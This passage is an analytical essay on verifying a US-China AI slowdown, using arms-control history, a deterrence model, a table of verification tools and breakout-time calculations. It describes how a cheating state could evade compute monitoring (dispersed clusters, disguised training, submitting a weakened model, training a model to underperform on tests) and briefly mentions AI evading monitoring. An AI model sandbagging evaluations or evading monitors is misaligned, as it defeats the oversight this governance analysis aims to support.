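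The ABM Treaty also survived a serious violation. In 1983 American satellites spotted a large radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, where the treaty did not allow one. The Soviet Union denied the violation until 1989, when it agreed to dismantle the radar. The United States could spend six years arguing because one radar did not give the Soviet Union a working national defence. It might have acted within weeks if the violation had threatened to disarm it. The treaty lasted until 2002, when the United States withdrew, after six months' notice, to build missile defences.

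### What limits do to a race

Under all three agreements, the rivals put more effort into the weapons or activities that were not limited. This was fairly harmless when nuclear tests moved underground, but more dangerous when the superpowers added warheads to their missiles. For AI, a limit on the largest training runs would encourage labs to get more out of smaller ones. A limit based on perplexity would leave them free to do more reinforcement learning. If governments limited commercial labs but not military ones, some of the best researchers might move to secret projects that rivals understand even less.

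Some of that effort could also build up and take effect all at once when the limit ends. If research halves the computing power needed for a given result every year, the first unrestricted training run after a three-year cap would get eight times as much out of the same chips. OpenAI's rapid improvement in 2026 may have been a small example, if the company did apply two years of research at once. A slowdown that ended this way would turn a gradual power shift into a sudden one.

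A fixed end date makes it easier to prepare for the jump in activity when a pause ends, but it also lets each side plan to be ready first. SALT I avoided this problem because both governments kept to the freeze after it expired in 1977 while they negotiated a new treaty. The nuclear test moratorium had no agreed end date, and the Soviet Union gave only two days' warning before it resumed testing. The Washington Naval Treaty required two years' notice, which suited battleships that took three years to build. An AI agreement would need a notice period longer than the breakout time, which is how long one side would take to gain a decisive lead after resuming development.

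The limits also had benefits. Governments saved money on battleships and missile defences, which eased the kind of financial pressure that worried Eisenhower in 1953. The Washington treaty and the 1972 agreements also gave governments better information about their rivals' forces. The test moratorium, which provided almost no such information, was the only one of the three to end in a surprise.

McDonnell draws a similar lesson from the moratorium, from a failed proposal for mutual surveillance flights, and from the talks that led to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. He finds that cooperation between nuclear rivals lasts when neither side expects to gain on the other, leaders think long-term, and cheating is hard to hide. Three cases are too few to show which condition matters most, and the conditions are not independent. Kennedy's advisers, for example, began to think short-term partly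 because they could not rule out cheating. An AI slowdown would have particular trouble meeting the first condition, because each government sees AI as a source of power over the other.

### Did limits bring calm, or did calm bring limits?

These agreements limited arms for about 46 years in total, and no two parties went to war with each other while their limits were in force. This is some evidence against the idea that an agreed limit invites attack. But even if the chance of war had been 2 percent every year with or without limits, there would still be a 39 percent chance of 46 peaceful years. Rivals are also more likely to sign agreements when they are already less likely to fight.

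Relations sometimes improved without an agreed limit on arms. In March 1913 Churchill noted that Britain and Germany were getting on better, although Germany had ignored his first offer of a pause in shipbuilding and was building more ships.

The test ban is the clearest sign that relations between governments can matter more than the terms of an agreement. In April 1959 the United States offered to ban only tests in the atmosphere, and Khrushchev rejected the offer as a deception. He accepted a fairly similar ban in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. Both governments had also just finished large series of atmospheric tests, so they had less to lose by stopping. Either the crisis or the completed tests could explain the agreement, and both probably helped.

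But limits can outlast the good relations that made them possible. Japan formally kept to the battleship limits for five years after it invaded Manchuria in 1931, and the ABM Treaty survived the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan and the tense early 1980s. If the agreements had only reflected goodwill, the parties would have dropped them sooner. Japan may have stayed in its treaty partly because it had to give notice before leaving, and the superpowers in theirs because neither wanted to pay for a missile-defence race.

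Washington and Beijing could therefore benefit from a limit on AI without trusting each other for long, but they might need a serious shock before they agreed to one. The Hugging Face incident was not enough to persuade Trump. If a later incident frightened both governments as the Cuban missile crisis frightened Washington and Moscow, they might accept terms that they would reject today.

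## Could an AI slowdown be verified well enough to be safe?

Even if a shock persuaded Washington and Beijing to limit AI, each would want to know whether the other was keeping to the limit. They could live with missing a small violation. A dangerous one they would have to catch while they could still do something about it. So a limit is safe enough if

breakout time > time to detect cheating + time to respond

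Suppose one side needs twelve months of cheating to gain a dangerous lead, and the other side needs three months to confirm its suspicions and restart its own AI development. Monitors then have nine months to detect the cheating. *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) calls the discovery of a forbidden training run "information, not a warning" if it comes only after the lab has finished and copied the model.

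### What inspectors learn besides compliance

Debs and Monteiro showed that hidden arming can cause a war. Inspections could expose it, but states seldom allow them. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that this is because inspections must reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting state could use what it learned to attack or out-arm the other. For example, an inspector who checks a military base for banned missiles also sees how well the base is defended.

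The first requirement depends on how fast a cheat could succeed. In a simplified version of their model, which leaves out discounting, a state considers arming in secret for a month:

- λ is the chance that the secret work succeeds that month.
- τ is the chance that monitors catch it if it does not.
- R is what the state gains from the deal and would lose if the deal ended.
- G is what success would be worth to it, compared with getting caught.
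- k is what the secret work costs.

The state complies if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)]R ≥ λG − k

The left side multiplies what the state would lose if the deal ended by the chance that it ends, which happens if the secret work succeeds or is discovered. The right side is the average profit from cheating. With invented values of 20 for R, 100 for G and 0.5 for k, monitors need a 6 percent chance of catching secret work that has a 2 percent chance of success each month. They need an 18 percent chance if the monthly chance of success is 5 percent, and a 42 percent chance if it is 10 percent.

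Coe and Vaynman find that if monitoring revealed only whether a state was complying, some level of it would always make a deal possible, however tempting the weapon was. This assumes that secret work is unlikely to succeed in any single period. The obstacle is therefore what else the inspectors see. In some cases, no level of inspection works, because monitoring good enough to deter cheating would reveal so much that the inspecting state would rather exploit that information than keep the deal.

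"Why Arms Control Is So Rare" tests whether states reject inspections that would reveal too much, using three cases that include the interwar years and the Cold War. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that would have shown how weak its forces were, and the naval limits succeeded because spies could check them. In the Cold War, most agreements covered weapons that each side could count on its own, and the superpowers accepted inspectors only where they thought the inspections would reveal little else. Three cases are a small sample, but their arms races account for almost 40 percent of the world's arming over two centuries.

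### Is AI in a "dead zone"?

Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, ask how the civilian uses of a technology affect the chances of controlling its military ones. Two features matter most: whether the civilian and military versions look different, and how widely the technology has spread through the economy and the armed forces. A missile silo is easy to distinguish from civilian structures, and inspecting one reveals little about the rest of the country. A fermenter may be making beer, vaccines or a biological weapon, and inspecting it could expose trade secrets in the surrounding factory.

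In their chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Volpe argue that AI falls in the "dead zone" for arms control, where military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart and inspections would reveal too much. The same model can plan deliveries or an invasion, and checking which it does would mean examining its code, its training data and how armies and companies use it. They therefore reject the popular idea of copying the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors can visit nuclear power plants without learning much about a country's conventional forces.

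Their alternative is an "AI cartel" of the leading states and companies, which would make military AI easy to recognise. Members might digitally watermark military systems, run them on distinctive chips or keep them on separate networks. They might also supply military AI only to countries that did the same. Companies would join to win government contracts or to avoid exclusion. American chemical firms backed the ban on chemical weapons partly because being shut out of the regulated market could have cost them as much as $600 million a year.

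The cartel would not slow AI down, and unless its members inspected each other, it would do little about a state that left the watermark off. In a footnote, Vaynman and Volpe say even this arrangement would fail if a secret advantage lasted long or was large enough to eliminate an adversary. People who fear superintelligence are worried about this kind of advantage. Vaynman and Volpe also expected commercial labs to keep announcing their breakthroughs, but the labs' unreleased models make that doubtful.

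The dead zone describes AI's uses better than its hardware. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips, a lot of electricity and parts that very few companies make. Daley places these computing clusters somewhere between missile silos and fermenters in how easily they can be verified, because outsiders can see the building but not what it is for.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, July 2025) draws a similar distinction. It judges that nobody could yet verify rules on what data centres compute, but that five years of serious effort, perhaps less, would make it possible. For rules on AI in weapons, it expects only limited verification even after five years. On this view, a limit on training is easier to verify than the Shenzhen understanding, which concerns how armies use AI.

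### The tools

The main ideas for verifying a slowdown are a few years old. In 2023 Yonadav Shavit proposed that inspectors check a lab's training records by rerunning parts of the training, and Mauricio Baker concluded from nuclear history that the problems of verification would be manageable if governments prepared early. Later work mostly covers how to build the verification system and where it would fail.

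| Tool | What it can reveal | How a cheat could evade it | Does it exist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip counts and supply-chain tracking | New chips that never reach a declared site | Smuggle chips, or use ones sold before tracking began | Partly. Researchers can trace most chips to an owner, but the rivals share no register |
| Satellite images | Large data centres | Use small or disguised buildings | Yes |
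| Electricity records | Heavy, constant power use | Generate power on site, or hide among factories | The records exist, but a rival would need access to them |
| Power meters inside data centres | Training disguised as other work | Train somewhere undeclared | In research |
| Inspectors | Extra chips, tampering, false declarations | Delay or refuse access | Governments could start quickly if they agreed |
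| Checks built into chips | Which computations a chip performed | Use older chips, or hack the check | Some features exist, but new ones would take years |
| Training records | A declared run that was larger than stated | Leave the run out of the records | In research |
| Whistleblowers and spying | Secret projects and their purpose | Keep the team small, or plant false leads | Yes, but unreliable |

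Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, sort verification tools by whether they track new chips, check known ones or find hidden ones. They expect efforts to find hidden chips to fail first.

New chips are fairly easy to track. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits. A secret factory for leading AI chips is not feasible today. As a last resort, governments could halt production.

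The chips already sold are a bigger problem. The research group Epoch AI counted 20.2 million leading AI chips worldwide. It could link 15.7 million to the companies that own them, but it had located the buildings for only 15 percent. Koopmanschap and Barten, who use Epoch's data, think further work would trace many of the rest and leave something like a million chips unaccounted for. The largest hidden cluster could therefore have up to roughly a million chips, which is a very high limit.

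Satellites are better at finding large data centres than small ones. A data centre with 10,000 chips as powerful as Nvidia's H100 uses about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers that look unusual on such a small building. One program for spotting data centres in satellite images found every site above that size in its sample and missed all four below it. The cooling equipment for 1,000 chips looks like a hospital's, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container. Electricity records can also be ambiguous, because smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines draw a lot of power day and night too.

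A cheat could therefore split 20,000 chips among twenty ordinary-looking buildings. Training a model across scattered sites used to be inefficient, but Harack and colleagues assume that it will soon be nearly as efficient as using one site, so that their proposals will still work if that happens. A state might also manage to hide one big site. Koopmanschap and Barten say that nobody can rule out a concealed cluster of even 100,000 chips, though hiding it would be difficult. They add that intelligence agencies may be able to see more than published research suggests.

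Verification looks more hopeful at declared data centres. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) shows that a power meter outside the chips can detect when a site that claims to be answering users' questions is secretly training a model. When chips train a model in step, their power use rises and falls in a regular pattern, which the detector picks up. Over a long run, it caught most of the disguised training within a day, even when the operator tried to conceal it. However, an operator who wanted to cheat would have reason to find a training method that avoids this pattern.

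The harder question is how to check what a lab computed without copying its secrets. Harack and colleagues propose the following steps:

1. A device in the data centre produces a short code from the data passing through. The code does not reveal the data, but nobody can later swap in different data without the code failing to match.
2. Both governments jointly build and guard a separate data centre on neutral ground.
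3. The lab sends its real data and programs there, and the computers confirm that they match the codes.
4. The computers run the agreed tests and report only whether the lab broke the rules.

The device could be part of the chip, since some leading chips can already protect and certify a computation. Adding new functions to chips would take several years, and neither government could easily prove that the other's chips had no hidden functions. Equipment on the network cables might be ready after several months of concentrated work, because it can use older, simpler electronics that both sides can inspect. Harack and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how hard or expensive this would be across whole countries.

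Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, still thinks such tools could make rules credible without exposing the secrets of states or firms. Daley is less confident, because even a narrow stream of reports would show over time how often a lab trains, how reliable its chips are and how quickly the country could mobilise them. AI would help monitors infer these details as well as spot cheating, so the other side might be less willing to let in better monitors.

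Harack and Daley could both be right, because Harack's method protects the contents of the data, while Daley worries that the pattern of activity around it could leak information. A government might accept that leak if its military AI ran somewhere else, which is why Harack and colleagues advise states to keep AI data centres away from sensitive sites. But then the military sites would need checking too.

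No verification tool can determine how much doubt is acceptable, and opponents of a treaty can always describe one more way to cheat. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to check a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgements, and as Daley points out, neither came from a seismologist.

### How long would a secret run take?

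Suppose that a model becomes dangerous if its training takes 10²⁷ operations. A state has hidden 20,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, which is about the speed of an H100. In practice a training run keeps chips busy only part of the time, so assume 40 percent. Together they manage

20,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 8 × 10¹⁸ operations a second

and the run takes 125 million seconds, or about four years. With 200,000 hidden chips it takes about 145 days.

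To have a 90 percent chance of discovering the four-year run before it ends, monitors need about a 5 percent chance of finding it in any given month. For the 145-day run, they need a 38 percent chance each month. The larger cluster used for the shorter run would be easier to find because it would draw some 200 megawatts, but monitors would have much less time to recover from mistakes.

Better algorithms shorten both runs by letting a lab train the same model with fewer operations. In the table, the number needed halves each year, which is only an illustrative assumption.

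| Years of progress | Operations needed | 20,000 hidden chips | 200,000 hidden chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁷ | 4 years | 145 days |
| 1 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 2 years | 72 days |
| 2 | 2.5 × 10²⁶ | 1 year | 36 days |
| 3 | 1.25 × 10²⁶ | 181 days | 18 days |

If the other side needs 90 days to respond, monitors initially have 55 days to find the larger cluster. A year later they have no time to find it, because the training run takes less than 90 days. After three years, they still have 91 days to find the smaller cluster.

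A cheat can exploit this by waiting for better algorithms. A training run started immediately on 20,000 chips would take four years. If the cheat waits 18 months first, the run takes only 1.4 years and finishes after 2.9 years in total. An inspector who finds no secret training in the first year therefore learns little about whether it will happen later.

The amount of computation assumed necessary for a dangerous model matters even more. Koopmanschap and Barten compare four proposed agreements that would ban training runs above limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. If 10²⁵ operations were enough to train a dangerous model, 20,000 chips could do it in about two weeks. No verification system would be fast enough to stop that, so the only defence would be to ensure that nobody had 20,000 hidden chips.

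A state could also break out faster by openly using its declared chips than by using hidden ones. If it had a million declared chips, it could announce that it was leaving the agreement and finish the 10²⁷ run in 29 days. Everyone would know at once, and the other side could do the same with its own chips. That race would be frightening, but neither side would start it with much of a secret lead. To get more time than this, governments would have to switch off or dismantle chips that also do useful work.

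### What should the agreement limit?

One large advantage of a limit on compute is that a rival can check it while a training run is still going on. But as algorithms improve, the same compute produces a more capable model. Mowshowitz quotes a researcher at METR who thinks gains in efficiency explain much of the recent acceleration. Governments could lower the limit every year to keep up, but they would then have to look for smaller and smaller clusters. A model can also gain abilities after training if it uses more compute on each answer.

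Capability tests come closer to measuring what governments fear. An agreement could use them to ban any model that can break into a well-defended network, for example, however it was trained. But a test comes after training, and a state could submit its second-best model or train a model to do badly. The tests also have no natural scale. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI ability has units of equal size, as a thermometer does, so nobody can say that one step up a benchmark is as big as the next.

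OpenAI suggests using perplexity, which is at least a continuous measure of how well a model predicts text. Pachocki expects important new abilities to appear when the logarithm of OpenAI's perplexity falls to about 0.68–0.7.

Kaplan's first objection was that a model's loss (the logarithm of its perplexity) doesn't reflect what later training adds. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网, gives his figures. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on a combined measure of ability that Anthropic uses. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 to o3's 149. A limit on how low loss could go would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, the more capable model.

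A lab could easily game the number, he adds, by changing its training so that the number looked worse while the model stayed just as good. His third objection is that companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of AI that departs from what people intend. Anthropic has thousands of training exercises of this kind, and there is evidence that faulty ones contributed to some of the recent incidents.

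Even honest labs would have trouble comparing their perplexity figures. Models read text in pieces called tokens, and Anthropic's models split words into more tokens than OpenAI's do. This lowers their perplexity per token, so a simple comparison would put Anthropic much closer to any limit, according to *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026). OpenAI researchers replied that they could easily adjust for this. Two American companies could probably agree on an adjustment, but a Chinese lab would have a harder time because OpenAI's published figures come from a test on its own private code.

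Kaplan would keep loss as a measure and add how capable the finished model is, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. The last measure is perhaps the most relevant to a sudden shift in power, but it concerns work inside a lab, where a foreign government can see the least.

Amodei's newest proposal would impose waiting periods instead. InfoQ's *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026) reports that on 30 November he said Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks. He also wants a law requiring labs to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve later ones. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait. The rule is simple and directly targets AI that builds better AI. Outside evaluators with access to the company could check compliance, but Beijing could hardly tell from a distance what an American lab's model was working on during the wait.

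Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, prefers a cap on compute, with waiting periods as his second choice. He objects to any rule that restricts only finished models, because labs would keep discovering better algorithms. The table above supports his objection, since breakout time shrinks every year if research continues at full speed under a limit on training runs. A cap on all the compute labs use, including for experiments, would also slow that research.

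In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026), who once led the risk group of the international body against money laundering, doubts that the two governments could ever agree on a speed of AI development. She proposes that they agree instead on warning signs, such as a rapid rise in the share of AI research done by AI alone, that would require certain kinds of work to slow or stop. This requires less of both sides at first, but the argument over whether a warning sign had appeared would come at the worst moment, when each side feared that the other was close to a breakthrough.

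Whether a rival can check a limit matters more for preventing war than how accurate the limit is. That favours a limit on compute, with capability tests to show when it has become too high.

### Missed cheating and false alarms

A verification system can fail by missing a real violation or by reporting one that never happened. Either failure could lead to war, but in different ways.

When monitors miss cheating, the honest side may discover that its rival is far ahead. A milder slowdown is easier to verify well enough because the cheater gains less. If both sides agree to work at half their normal pace and one secretly works at full pace for a year, it gains six months of progress. If they had agreed to stop completely, it would have gained twelve. The gain would probably be smaller in either case, because the cheater could use only its hidden chips. Coe and Vaynman similarly argue that a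 limit of a hundred nuclear bombs needs less monitoring than a limit of zero, because a few extra bombs matter less to a state whose rival already has a hundred.

False alarms are likely because a country that is complying can look as if it is cheating. Coe and Vaynman argue that Saddam Hussein obstructed UN inspectors because he feared that the United States would use the inspections to help overthrow him, not because he had weapons to hide. His obstruction helped bring about the 2003 invasion. China might likewise refuse to let inspectors into a military data centre where it was breaking no rules, and some officials in Washington would take the refusal as proof of cheating.

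The two countries would not face these dangers equally. Beijing would learn a good deal about any American cheating from the American press, employees who talk, and companies seeking investors. Washington would learn much less about Chinese cheating from such sources, so it would ask for more inspections in China. But the Chinese government hides more and would have more to lose by allowing them.

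A partly verified slowdown may be observed by only one side, which would then face the strategic disadvantage that *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) warns of in a unilateral slowdown. Even incomplete monitoring can reduce this danger considerably. A secret run of 10²⁷ operations could finish in 29 days on a million hidden chips, but would take at least 289 days if monitors could rule out any hidden total above 100,000. That would give both governments more time to detect the run, though it would not prove that nobody is cheating.

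A modest slowdown with imperfect checks is probably safer than an open race, provided that it starts while breakout times are still long and that states respond to suspected cheating with another inspection, and then by resuming development, rather than with an airstrike. A complete halt just short of superintelligence might be more dangerous than an open race, because even a small secret effort could then be decisive.

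The United States and China could also start with monitoring alone, before agreeing to any slowdown. Daley describes an agreement under which they would declare every large training run in advance and let monitors watch it, without limiting its size. A country that was ahead and expected a lasting monopoly would refuse. But if neither country were sure of staying ahead, both might value advance notice of the other's training runs, and they would find out which monitoring tools worked before their safety depended on them.
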